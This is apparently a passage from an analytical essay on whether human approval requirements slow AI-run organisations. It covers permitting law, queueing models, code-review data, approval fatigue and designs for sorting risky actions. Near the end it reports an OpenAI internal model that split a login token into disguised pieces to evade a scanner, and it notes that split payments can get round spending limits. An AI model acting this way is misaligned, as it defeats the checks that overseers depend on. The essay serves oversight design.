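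These orders complicate the vetocracy argument. Fukuyama admires systems in which somebody has the power to decide, but that person can also refuse. In the parking-lot model, a single permit holder is better for drivers than five because the single holder wants their money. An official who wouldn't approve a wind project at any price has no such incentive, and the developer can't get around that official by satisfying everybody else. Another difficulty is that a lawsuit ended the freeze. BAAJA's limits on NEPA suits would not have prevented that lawsuit, since the states relied mainly on a general ban on arbitrary agency decisions.

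BAAJA also tries to weaken this veto. Its two Democratic sponsors, Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse, had broken off talks in December 2025 after Interior halted five offshore wind projects. Under the Senate amendment, agencies may revoke or alter an existing permit only in listed circumstances. Earthjustice thinks this protection is probably meant to stop the targeting of projects such as wind farms. A developer whose application fails can also sue if officials have been refusing its type of project in bad faith. The court compares refusals with those of the previous ten years, and the government may offer a lawful reason for the pattern.

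The main protection starts only when a project has every federal permit it needs. It would have covered Revolution Wind but not the SunZia power line in 2012, when the Defense Department withdrew its support for the route before the developer had its permits.

Besides wind farms, it also covers logging, mining and drilling on public land, and Earthjustice found no exception for a permit that an earlier administration issued illegally. An agency may step in to prevent harm to health or the environment only if the harm is "immediate". Earthjustice thinks this would keep an agency from stepping in against a project that slowly raises the risk of cancer. Bookbinder adds that courts will presume a refusal is unlawful while still presuming that an approval is correct.

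A mistaken approval does more harm when nobody can withdraw the permit. Suppose an agency would once have noticed a slow leak from a mine after five years and tightened the permit, but now has to let the leak run for 25, causing about five times as much damage. With the error rates used earlier for Sah and Stiglitz's model, one more approver at the start is justified once harm grows 4.75 times, so this mine should face an extra check before it opens. BAAJA makes permits harder to change and also reduces the review before they are issued. The model can support either change, but each one weakens the case for the other.

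## Whether human approvals would bring an AI-run organization to a halt

SunZia's developer spent years seeking approval for one project from many approvers. In an AI-run company, a few approvers would instead face requests from hundreds or thousands of agents. The company can double its agents in an afternoon, but its approvers won't read any faster. If every action needs a person's approval, the time approvers have to read requests limits what the company can do, however capable its agents become.

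### A thousand agents and one reader

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days, while one researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told them what to do first. The proof was 13 million lines long. At one line a second, a person would need about 450 eight-hour days to read it.

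Two months later the ratio was more extreme. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. Their help included 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, and an automatic classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran. If a person had done that checking instead, and each agent had asked for approval only once an hour, the person would have received 28,700 requests, about 360 days' work at 80 a day.

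Smaller teams of agents can also produce more than one person could comfortably read. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. They produced 100,000 lines for about $20,000, without active human intervention.

The agents in these projects wrote the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody had to read 13 million lines to trust the result. Most companies lack this advantage, because no program can check in the same way whether to drop a supplier or settle a complaint. In Oreskovic's *How to run a company* (2026), Diya Jolly of the accounting software firm Xero says that an agent can go pretty far alone when the task has a clear answer, but that it is hard to take people out of decisions that need judgment. Zach Maybury, the technology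 chief of the betting company DraftKings, said at the same conference, "We will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops."

How many agents one person can supervise depends on how often they ask. Let c be the number of requests a person can handle in a day, r the number each agent makes, and k the number of people who must approve each one. The approvers can keep up only if

agents per approver ≤ c/(r × k).

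A person who handles 80 requests in an eight-hour day spends six minutes on each. If each agent makes ten requests a day and each request needs one approval, that person can keep up with eight agents. A team of 1,000 agents would need 125 approvers, or 250 if each request needed two approvals. If a new model doubled the agents' speed, the company would have to double its approvers to keep up.

### How long a request waits

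Delays become serious before the approvers reach their limit. Let λ be the number of requests that arrive each day and μ the number an approver can handle. A new request finds L others at the approver's desk on average, and each takes 1/μ of a day. Including its own review, it spends

T = (L + 1)/μ

days there. The average number at the desk also equals the number arriving per day times the days each one stays, so L = λT. Substituting that into the first equation gives

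T = 1/(μ − λ).

The average time therefore depends on the gap between capacity and arrivals. The times below assume that three approvers must each agree in turn and that each can handle 80 requests a day.

| Requests per day | Average time at each approver | Average time for all three |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.025 working days | 0.075 working days |
| 70 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 75 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 79 | 1 | 3 |
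| 100 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

A 13% increase in requests, from 70 a day to 79, makes the average time ten times as long. A company could therefore add agents for months with little sign of trouble and then run into serious delays after one more small expansion.

At 100 requests a day, the first approver, who can review 80, falls 20 further behind every day. After 50 working days the backlog is 1,000 requests, and a new one waits two and a half weeks for review. The company hasn't stopped, since up to 80 actions a day still go through, but adding agents lengthens the queue without raising output.

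The organization could halt if requests expire. Suppose each request becomes useless after five working days, perhaps because prices have changed or another agent has altered the same file. The backlog passes 400 requests after 20 days. From then on, an approver who takes requests in order of arrival reads only expired ones, and nothing useful gets through. The approver can prevent this by discarding expired requests unread. Most of the 80 daily reviews are then useful again, but about 20 requests a day never get an answer.

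The formula assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, and that review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that approvers take requests in order, work at a steady speed and never send anything back. Under these assumptions, requests leave one desk in the same random pattern as they arrived, so the formula also works for the next desk.

Waits in real offices can be shorter or longer than these. With 79 requests arriving a day, a request would spend half a day at the first desk, rather than a full day, if every review took exactly six minutes. The wait would be longer if the agents all finished at the same hour. These times are also long-run averages, and an approver who starts with an empty desk and receives 79 requests a day could take more than a year to fall that far behind.

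Returned requests cause more delay. Suppose 70 new requests arrive each day, and each of the three approvers sends back one in ten for changes and then reviews it again. Each approver then handles about 78 requests a day instead of 70, and the average time to get all three approvals rises from 0.3 days to 1.5. Bowen showed that an applicant who keeps trying can overcome the multiplied probabilities in Oakland, but in a busy office each new try also delays everyone else's requests.

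The assumption most likely to fail is that people will keep working the same way as the queue of approvals grows. They may instead read faster, hire help or change the approval rule.

### Code review when AI writes the code

Software companies have already faced such a queue. A programmer usually submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code that a colleague reads before anyone merges it into the product. AI has made writing these changes much faster, but people still do much of the reading.

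Faros AI's *AI Engineering Report 2026* covers 22,000 developers and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. The median time in review grew by 441.5%, to more than five times as long. The median wait before a first review grew by 156.6%, and 31.3% more changes were merged without any review. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of AI from those of anything else that changed between those quarters, and Faros AI sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it has a commercial interest in companies worrying about their data. Agents acting on their own opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests, so these delays arose while people were still submitting nearly all of the work.

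University researchers found a similar strain but no halt in a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*). The firm supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. In June 2025 its technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the firm was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

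| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a person wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

Each reviewer's load doubled, but the median reviewer still commented in only about three reviews a month. Nearly all the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. This supports the premise that the amount of careful reading doesn't grow with the volume of work.

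If the company had still required written comments on 39% of changes, and each reviewer had still managed only three such reviews a month, it could have merged about 1.5 times as many changes as in early 2025, because it had 1.5 times as many reviewers. It actually produced 3.1 times as many, so the old standard would have cut its output roughly in half. That is a large loss, but the company would still have produced more than it did before AI.

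Late in the study, the company began using AI to approve some changes automatically, bypassing its human reviewers. Changes written with AI still took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging. The share of changes that the company later undid did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, though a slow-acting security flaw might not have shown up yet. The company had many new programs and no limit on spending for AI tools, so an older firm might gain less and find its reviews harder to automate.

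Giving reviewers AI tools of their own may not be enough to help them keep up. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56% of them and easier for 22%. Of those who answered a question about speed, 68% said that AI made their own reviewing faster. Yet people who used AI for reviews reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, probably because people with long queues had more reason to try the tools. Only about 9% of the developers invited took part, and those with the longest queues may have been especially keen to complain, or too busy to reply.

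Part of the reason is that AI can increase both the number of reviews and the work in each one, which raises the queue's arrival rate λ and lowers its service rate μ. In the same survey, 60% of respondents said they met overly large changes more often than before, and 13% said less often. Almost half said that authors were more often unable to explain their own changes. A reviewer then has to work out what the change is for, which used to be the author's job. Baolin and Harvey likewise report in *Balancing AI tensions* that developers often spend the time they save writing code on checking it.

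Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code and found that delays grew 3.5-fold even as reviewers approved a larger share of the changes. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' changes that nobody reviewed was falling in public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) links some ways of working with several agents to shorter delays. These studies suggest that longer queues are not inevitable, but they are observational, and projects that attract good reviewers may also be quicker to use agents well.

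### Approval by people outside the team

A code reviewer usually works on the same team as the author. Some companies also require approval from a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee that approves changes to important systems. *Streamlining change approval*, from DORA, Google's research program on how companies deliver software, finds that these approvals from outside the team slow delivery, and finds no evidence that a more formal outside process was associated with fewer failed changes.

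Besides delaying work, slow approval leads a team to save up changes and release many at once. A large release is harder to understand, and when it fails, it is harder to tell which change was responsible. A rule meant to reduce risk can therefore add some. AI agents would have the same reason to bundle actions if each request had to wait three days.

Other sources repeat the finding, although much of the evidence comes from the same research tradition. *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, a blog post by the software vendor Octopus Deploy, quotes the 2018 book *Accelerate*, which used surveys from 2014 to 2017. In those surveys, outside approval was correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* cites a finding that organizations with formal outside approval were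 2.6 times as likely to be low performers.

The lack of correlation between boards and failures is weaker evidence against boards than it seems. Suppose only companies with fragile systems set up boards, and 20% of their changes would fail without a board, compared with 10% at other companies. If the boards halved the failures, both groups would have a failure rate of 10%, and a survey would find no link between boards and failures. The evidence that boards slow companies down is more convincing, because an extra step takes time and the researchers have a plausible explanation of how boards cause delays.

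DORA prefers review by a colleague, supported by automatic tests, which still lets a company require that somebody other than the author approve each change. Its findings therefore count against distant approvers more than against approvals in general. But review by colleagues also became overloaded at the company that He and colleagues studied. DORA's advice, based on research from 2019 and earlier, works best when colleagues write code about as fast as they can read one another's.

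### Approvals that the company can't waive

A company can drop its own review rule when the queue gets too long, but it can't drop one set by law. The EU AI Act sets one in Article 14(5) for remote biometric identification, such as software that recognizes faces on a camera feed. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the organization using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

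Suppose a casino's cameras produce 400 possible matches a day, and a person can check 80. Checking each match once takes five people, and checking it twice takes ten. The two people assigned to a match can work at the same time, so the second check doesn't have to double the delay, as it would if one had to wait for the other to finish. But if either is absent, the casino can't act on that match.

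According to the act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the rule exists because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person concerned. The preamble allows the system's operator to be one of the two people checking a match, and adds that the requirement should not be an unnecessary burden. The rule also has an exception for police, migration, border control and asylum work where EU or national law treats the second check as disproportionate. Some of the agencies that could do a person the most harm by acting on a false match may therefore be exempt.

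The rule has been enacted but does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but a law adopted that summer postponed it without changing its wording. The EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the final vote, gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as December 2, 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then are covered only if somebody substantially modifies them later, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. So nobody yet knows from experience how much delay the second person causes. The rule is also much narrower than a general requirement that two people approve everything an AI agent does.

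In US environmental reviews, a person remains answerable for the study even if AI drafts most of it, because the National Environmental Policy Act requires a statement by "the responsible official". The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, part of the Department of Energy, has developed PermitAI, a set of AI tools for reviewers.

Faster drafting shortens only the part of a review spent on drafting. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) makes this point about software, using a management theory that a company doesn't raise its output by speeding up a step other than the slowest one. Suppose a two-year environmental review includes eight months of writing, and surveys, public comments and officials' decisions take up the rest. Even if AI reduced the writing time to nothing, the review would still take 16 months.

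Approval could also take longer. An official who could read ten drafts a year might receive thirty, while opponents use AI to write longer comments that the agency has to consider. Skimming the drafts would risk a lawsuit. Evidence on Forest Service delays suggests that hiring more officials would help, but an agency can't hire them as quickly as a developer can generate applications.

### How far a company resembles an anticommons

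So far, approvers have caused delays mainly because they are busy, not because they use their vetoes for their own benefit, as owners in an anticommons do.

A company is more like the single owner of the parking lot than the separate permit holders, because it bears the losses from all its approvers' delays and can order them to coordinate. Its managers can also overrule an approver or give the job to somebody else, so the company doesn't meet Fukuyama's definition of a vetocracy. The company that He and colleagues studied rebuilt its review process in less than a year, while Congress needed four years to pass its latest permitting law.

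A shared employer can also speed up a chain of approvals. Octopus Deploy surveyed approval practices and found that when a change needed approval from another department, chains that included the team's own manager did better than a single approval without the manager. It suggests that other departments respond faster to a manager who has already checked the request. This is a vendor's survey, and companies with good managers may simply work faster. Still, in the queue model, an extra approver adds delay, and the model doesn't account for trust between colleagues.

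But people with the same employer can have different interests. Suppose an action earns the company $1,000 if it goes well and costs $20,000 if it goes badly. The company gains on average as long as the chance of failure is below 4.8%. For the approver, credit for a success is worth $10 and blame for a failure is as bad as losing $2,000, so they do best to refuse anything with a chance of failure above 0.5%. The approver will therefore block every action between those two levels, even though the company would gain on average. Here, fear of blame causes the same excessive strictness that Parisi and colleagues modeled in separate agencies. A manager who overrules the approver takes on the blame if the action fails.

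Companies accumulate rules much as governments do. DORA warns against adding approvals after a failure, because the extra delay leads to larger releases and then to more failures. A company can abolish a rule without a public comment period, but somebody still has to propose abolishing it and accept responsibility if the rule would have caught the next failure. AI agents might make this accumulation worse, since they make many more actions possible and therefore more small failures that could prompt new rules.

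Outside approvers fit the original idea of the anticommons best. A company that needs consent from a data protection authority, a bank regulator and a business partner can't overrule any of them, and they don't share its losses. Their delays would matter more to an AI-run company than to an ordinary one. If agents cut the internal work on a new product from a year to a week but three outside approvals still take six months, nearly all of the time to launch is spent waiting for approval.

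Removing human approvers would not remove every veto problem. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents share things such as a budget or a group food order. In all four simulated settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some teams stalled as they grew. When the agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clear priorities improved the results. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents struggle to treat one another as independent peers without a clear hierarchy. The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's theorem had a leader and a single goal, which real departments and their agents often lack.

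A halt is therefore most plausible where the law or an outside party requires the approval and the approvers can't hire fast enough. Elsewhere, a manager who sees the queue growing can waive the approval. That keeps the company running, but the people meant to control its agents lose that control when the agents are busiest.

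## Whether approvers would approve without looking

An overloaded company could keep its approval rule and still avoid a backlog if its approvers approved requests without reading them. The agents would work at full speed and every action would have a person's signature, but nobody would be checking the actions.

In an eight-hour day, an approver who gets 100 requests has 4.8 minutes for each, and one who gets 1,000 has 29 seconds. The company with 1,000 agents needed 125 approvers to give every request six minutes. With only ten, each would get 1,000 requests a day. In the queue model, they keep up their careful pace and the requests pile up, but they could instead finish each day's requests by approving everything.

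People who face a long series of requests often stop examining them, a habit that software companies call approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking users to confirm what AI agents do.

### Permission requests from coding agents

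Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone doesn't show that they are careless, because most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful reader would also approve. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, but they may do so because they prefer another approach, so they aren't necessarily better at spotting danger in plans.

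Anthropic also tested this more directly. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, which should have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who click fastest may be more likely to reach 50 requests. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. Even so, about five in six testers approved the command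 at the point in the sessions when approval was lowest.

Many users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The data cover people who signed up in the five months before publication, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five or more a day. Such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start.

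Anthropic suggests a more charitable explanation, that experienced users may have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. They interrupt Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. This approach is reasonable when a mistake is easy to undo, but interrupting is too late once Claude has deleted a database. People also interrupt for reasons other than safety. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

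In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle the requests. Of the 107 who answered, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. But 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that is accurate, most of them give riskier requests more attention, which is sensible as long as they can recognize them.

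*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files, so even a careful reader could have missed the problem.

People can also approve too much when they have few requests to review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the others, spending about eight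 seconds on each decision.

Some of those approvals may have been reasonable. Nearly 90% of this group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome, while only 21% let it announce the trip publicly. Another group, which set rules in advance, received about 11 requests instead of 18 and approved 67% of the unrequested actions it was asked about. The two groups aren't fully comparable because the rules determined which requests participants saw, but having fewer requests didn't guarantee stricter decisions. Participants in every group reported feeling highly in control.

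### Drug alerts

Medicine has a longer record of people clicking past warnings. When a doctor orders a drug, software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can usually override the alert. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimates that doctors override 79.8% of alerts about drug combinations. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2% in 23 studies of many kinds of alert.

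Many of these overrides were correct. A doctor may know, for instance, that the patient has taken the drug before without trouble. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors reviewed a set of overrides, and the share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Two hospitals could therefore both override 90% of alerts, one safely and the other dangerously. Ray and Wilson (2026) note that researchers lack clear criteria for deciding when alert fatigue is present.

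When doctors ignore useful warnings, tiredness may not be the main reason. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 clinicians at health centers in and around New York. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one of them, so with three more reminders the acceptance rate was about a third of the original. But clinicians who saw more patients were just as likely to accept a reminder, and acceptance of new reminders didn't fall over the following months. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats for the same patient within a year. If people mainly ignore requests that seem pointless, approvers might still approve without looking even if a company hired more of them.

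Whether an alert stops a prescription also depends on how hard it is to override. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that one hospital's mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, its warnings 54% and its reminders 1%. But a hospital can't simply make every alert mandatory. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes an alert that doctors could barely override, meant to stop them from combining a blood thinner with a certain antibiotic. It delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

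The same review covers 69 studies, nearly all of which found that alerts improved prescribing. So a warning that doctors usually override can still be worth having if they heed it in some of the cases that matter.

### Officials who oversee algorithms

Governments often require a person to oversee an algorithm that helps decide who gets a benefit or goes to prison. Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 such policies found that the evidence suggested people can't oversee algorithms as the policies expect. It also found that the policies make it easier to justify a faulty algorithm, because a person is supposedly checking it. By that argument, a rubber stamp can be worse than no approval, because an agency might have hesitated to use the algorithm without a person overseeing it.

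Later work mostly agrees with Green about people's performance. Walter (2023), who cites Green, describes an online experiment in which participants failed to identify and improve incorrect recommendations. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports another in which people didn't learn to disregard poor advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, cites a study of 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced the radiologists' accuracy, whatever their experience.

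These people weren't rushing through a thousand requests, so giving approvers more time would not solve the whole problem. The EDPS suggests that some don't feel qualified to challenge the system, and others fear what will happen to them if they overrule it and it turns out to be right.

### Blame for errors and blame for delay

An approver can read a request, approve it without reading it, or leave it waiting unread. The choice depends on which mistakes get the approver into trouble, and it determines whether required approvals lead to gridlock or rubber-stamping.

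Let b be the share of requests that are bad, E the blame for approving a bad one, D the blame for holding up a good one, and c the effort of reading a request. Assume that reading always reveals whether a request is bad. On average, an approver receives blame of bE for approving a request unread and (1 − b)D for holding it up unread. The approver reads only if c is smaller than both.

The table shows blame and effort in dollars and assumes that 1% of requests are bad. Each approver's cheapest choice is in bold.

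| Approver | Blame for a bad approval | Blame for holding up a good request | Cost of approving unread | Cost of leaving it unread | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitting official | $2,000 | $1 | $20 | **$0.99** | $5 |
| Manager under competitive pressure | $100 | $50 | **$1** | $49.50 | $5 |
| Approver who answers for both | $2,000 | $50 | $20 | $49.50 | **$5** |

If an official approves a harmful project, the decision may end up in court or in the newspapers, while a delay mostly hurts the applicant. But a manager whose rivals release something every week hears about a delay the same day, while a bad approval may not cause trouble for months, and by then it can be hard to trace. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of changes after the technology chief set a target for output.

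The difference doesn't come from whether the approver works for a government or a company, since a bank's compliance officer may have the same incentives as the permitting official. BAAJA's deadlines and its limits on what courts may order push officials toward the manager's position. The two kinds of blame can also fall on different people in one company. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes engineers who hated approval requests, while security and legal concerns ruled out skipping them.

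Better agents make it more tempting to approve requests without reading them. If only one request in a thousand is bad, approving a request unread costs the approver in the last row an average of $2 instead of $20, which is less than the $5 cost of reading it. For that approver to keep reading, the company would have to raise the blame for a bad approval above $5,000. It would also have to keep the blame for delay high, or the approver could simply leave requests unanswered.

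### When approvers rely on one another

Suppose a request needs several approvers like the one in the last row, and none can see whether the others have read it. If a bad request gets through, each takes the full $2,000 of blame. Each would read every request as the only approver, but now each can hope that somebody else will read it.

Let r be the chance that each approver reads a given request, and n the number of approvers. A bad request gets past the other n − 1 with probability (1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹, so approving it unread costs $20 × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹ on average. If all of them behave alike, they settle where this equals the $5 cost of reading, so that

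(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1/4.

| Approvers | Chance that each one reads | Average number who read a request | Bad requests that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 1.5 | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 13% |
| 5 | 29% | 1.5 | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 1.4 | 21% |

Ten approvers together read little more than one does, and they let through a fifth of the bad requests. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, extra approvers can help because each examines every proposal. In a real office, everyone may know which approver is careful. That person then reads everything, and the other nine signatures add no protection.

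Even if approvers sign without looking, a request still has to wait for each of them. If each approver signs a week's requests in one sitting, a request waits about half a week for each signature, so five approvers in a row take about two and a half weeks, although each signature takes seconds. It may also be unclear who has the request, so approvers get less blame for the delay. A long chain of approvals can therefore be both slow and careless, as it was for Interstate 40's route through Overton Park.

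### Measuring whether approvers look

An approval rate can't show whether approvers read the requests. Suppose two approvers each receive 1,000 requests, ten of them bad, and each refuses 30, so both have an approval rate of 97%. One reads carefully and refuses nine of the bad requests along with 21 good ones. The other refuses requests at random and on average catches fewer than one of the bad ones.

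Planted errors would distinguish approvers who check requests from those who approve without looking. The company mixes in requests it knows are bad, records how many the approver refuses, and makes sure that none is carried out if approved. It also has to record how many good requests the approver refuses, because someone who refuses everything will catch every planted error.

The screening model uses these two rates. Suppose that 1% of actions are harmful and that each does 100 times as much damage as a good action brings in benefits. Without an approver, the average value per proposed action is −0.01, where 1 is the benefit of a good action. Yan's participants approved 94% of necessary actions and 40% of the others. An approver who approved good and harmful actions at those rates would raise the average to 0.53. An approver who passed every good action but caught only 5% of harmful ones,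 as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, would raise it to only 0.04.

Planted errors test only whether approvers catch the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant, and obvious ones make approvers look better than they are. Small tests are also imprecise. If an approver catches 16 out of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Planting many more would narrow the range, but approvers might start looking harder than usual.

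An audit of past decisions can estimate the share of bad requests an approver catches, with no need to plant any. Suppose an approver handles 10,000 requests and refuses 300, and a second reviewer with plenty of time finds that 60 of the refusals were justified. The reviewer also checks a random sample of the 9,700 approvals and finds that 0.4% were bad, which implies about 39 bad approvals. The approver caught about 60 of 99 bad requests, or 61%. In studies of drug alerts, pharmacists already do part of this by rechecking doctors' overrides. The second reviewer needs information from outside the agent's own summary, or both people may miss the same problems.

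Walter would use human monitors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm, and The Parliament Magazine calls for the EU AI Act to require tests of whether they do. A company that profits from speed has little reason to run such a test voluntarily, since a bad result would force it to slow down or admit that its approvals mean little. The act requires two people to check face matches but sets no minimum for how many false matches they must catch.

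## Ways to keep human authority without stopping the work

Some people think most of the trouble with accumulated approvals comes from how organizations design them, including which actions need approval, who gives it and what happens if nobody answers. Others focus on the number of approvals, with critics wanting fewer and defenders wanting to keep the existing ones. *Eight Pathways to Overcome Vetocracy and Unlock Abundance* (Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, collects design remedies for American government. Rinehart still considers clearing out old rules the best remedy, but several of his other proposals leave officials' authority in place and change how they use it.

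### Sorting actions by stakes and reversibility

An organization can reserve human approval for actions that could do serious harm or that nobody can undo. Some actions meet only one of these criteria. A $50,000 deposit is a lot of money, but it can be recovered if the supplier must return it on request. A rude email to a customer does little harm, but it can't be unsent. Deleting the only copy of a customer database meets both criteria, so a person should approve it before an agent does it.

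NEPA's categorical exclusions are a form of sorting, which AI companies also use. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI generally requires employees who use its coding agent, Codex, to run Auto-Review, a tool that judges each action and sends risky ones back to the employee.

Sorting decisions into classes shifts the argument from each decision to how the classes are defined. Law360's *FCC Eases Federal Enviro Reviews Of Broadband Projects* reports that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) voted to cut back environmental reviews of broadband projects substantially. In *American Broadband Deployment Act of 2025* (2026), the House Committee on Energy and Commerce backed a bill that would exempt certain changes to existing wireless sites from environmental and historic-preservation reviews. Both measures affect whether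 anyone examines a whole class of towers, without deciding on any particular one. In a company, the sales team will want refunds in the lowest class and the security team will want nearly everything in the highest. Having that argument once is better than having it 2,000 times a day, but whoever wins it has more power than any single approver.

Agents can also get around the sorting. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the model because its code contained a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when the code ran, so the scanned code never contained the whole token. Each step looked acceptable, though nobody would have approved the result. A spending limit has the same weakness,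 since an agent that needs approval for any payment above $10,000 can spend $12,000 in four payments of $3,000.

OpenAI paused its staff's access to the model and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the missed ones to be minor. The replay covered only a small set of cases, all of a kind OpenAI had already seen.

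### Two thousand actions and 240 readings

Suppose a company's agents propose 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day, and each of its three approvers can read 80. Together they can do 240 readings. If x actions go to all three approvers and y go to only one, then

3x + y ≤ 240.

If every reviewed action needs all three, they can cover 80 actions, or 4% of the total. If each needs only one, they can cover 240, or 12%. So at least 88% of the actions must go ahead without anyone reading them first, however the company divides the work.

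Using all 240 readings would be a mistake, because waits grow sharply as approvers near their limit. If each approver gets 60 requests a day instead of 80, the queue formula gives an average of 24 minutes at each desk. That leaves 180 readings, which the company might divide like this:

| Who decides | Actions per day | Share of all actions | Readings used |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three approvers | 20 | 1% | 60 |
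| One approver | 120 | 6% | 120 |
| Limits set beforehand | 1,860 | 93% | 0 |

Software enforces the limits automatically. An agent might be free to refund up to $200 at a time, edit test copies of a program and write to existing customers. The company also needs a daily limit on total refunds, perhaps $5,000, above which every refund goes to an approver. Without it, 1,860 refunds of $200 in one day would cost $372,000.

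Few actions justify three readers. At the error rates in the earlier screening example, the first reader stops 80% of the expected harm, the second another 16% and the third another 3.2%. When readers' time is limited, a second reader makes sense only for an action with at least five times the expected harm of the worst action still unread, and a third only at 25 times. Both thresholds would be higher if we counted the good actions that extra readers block by mistake.

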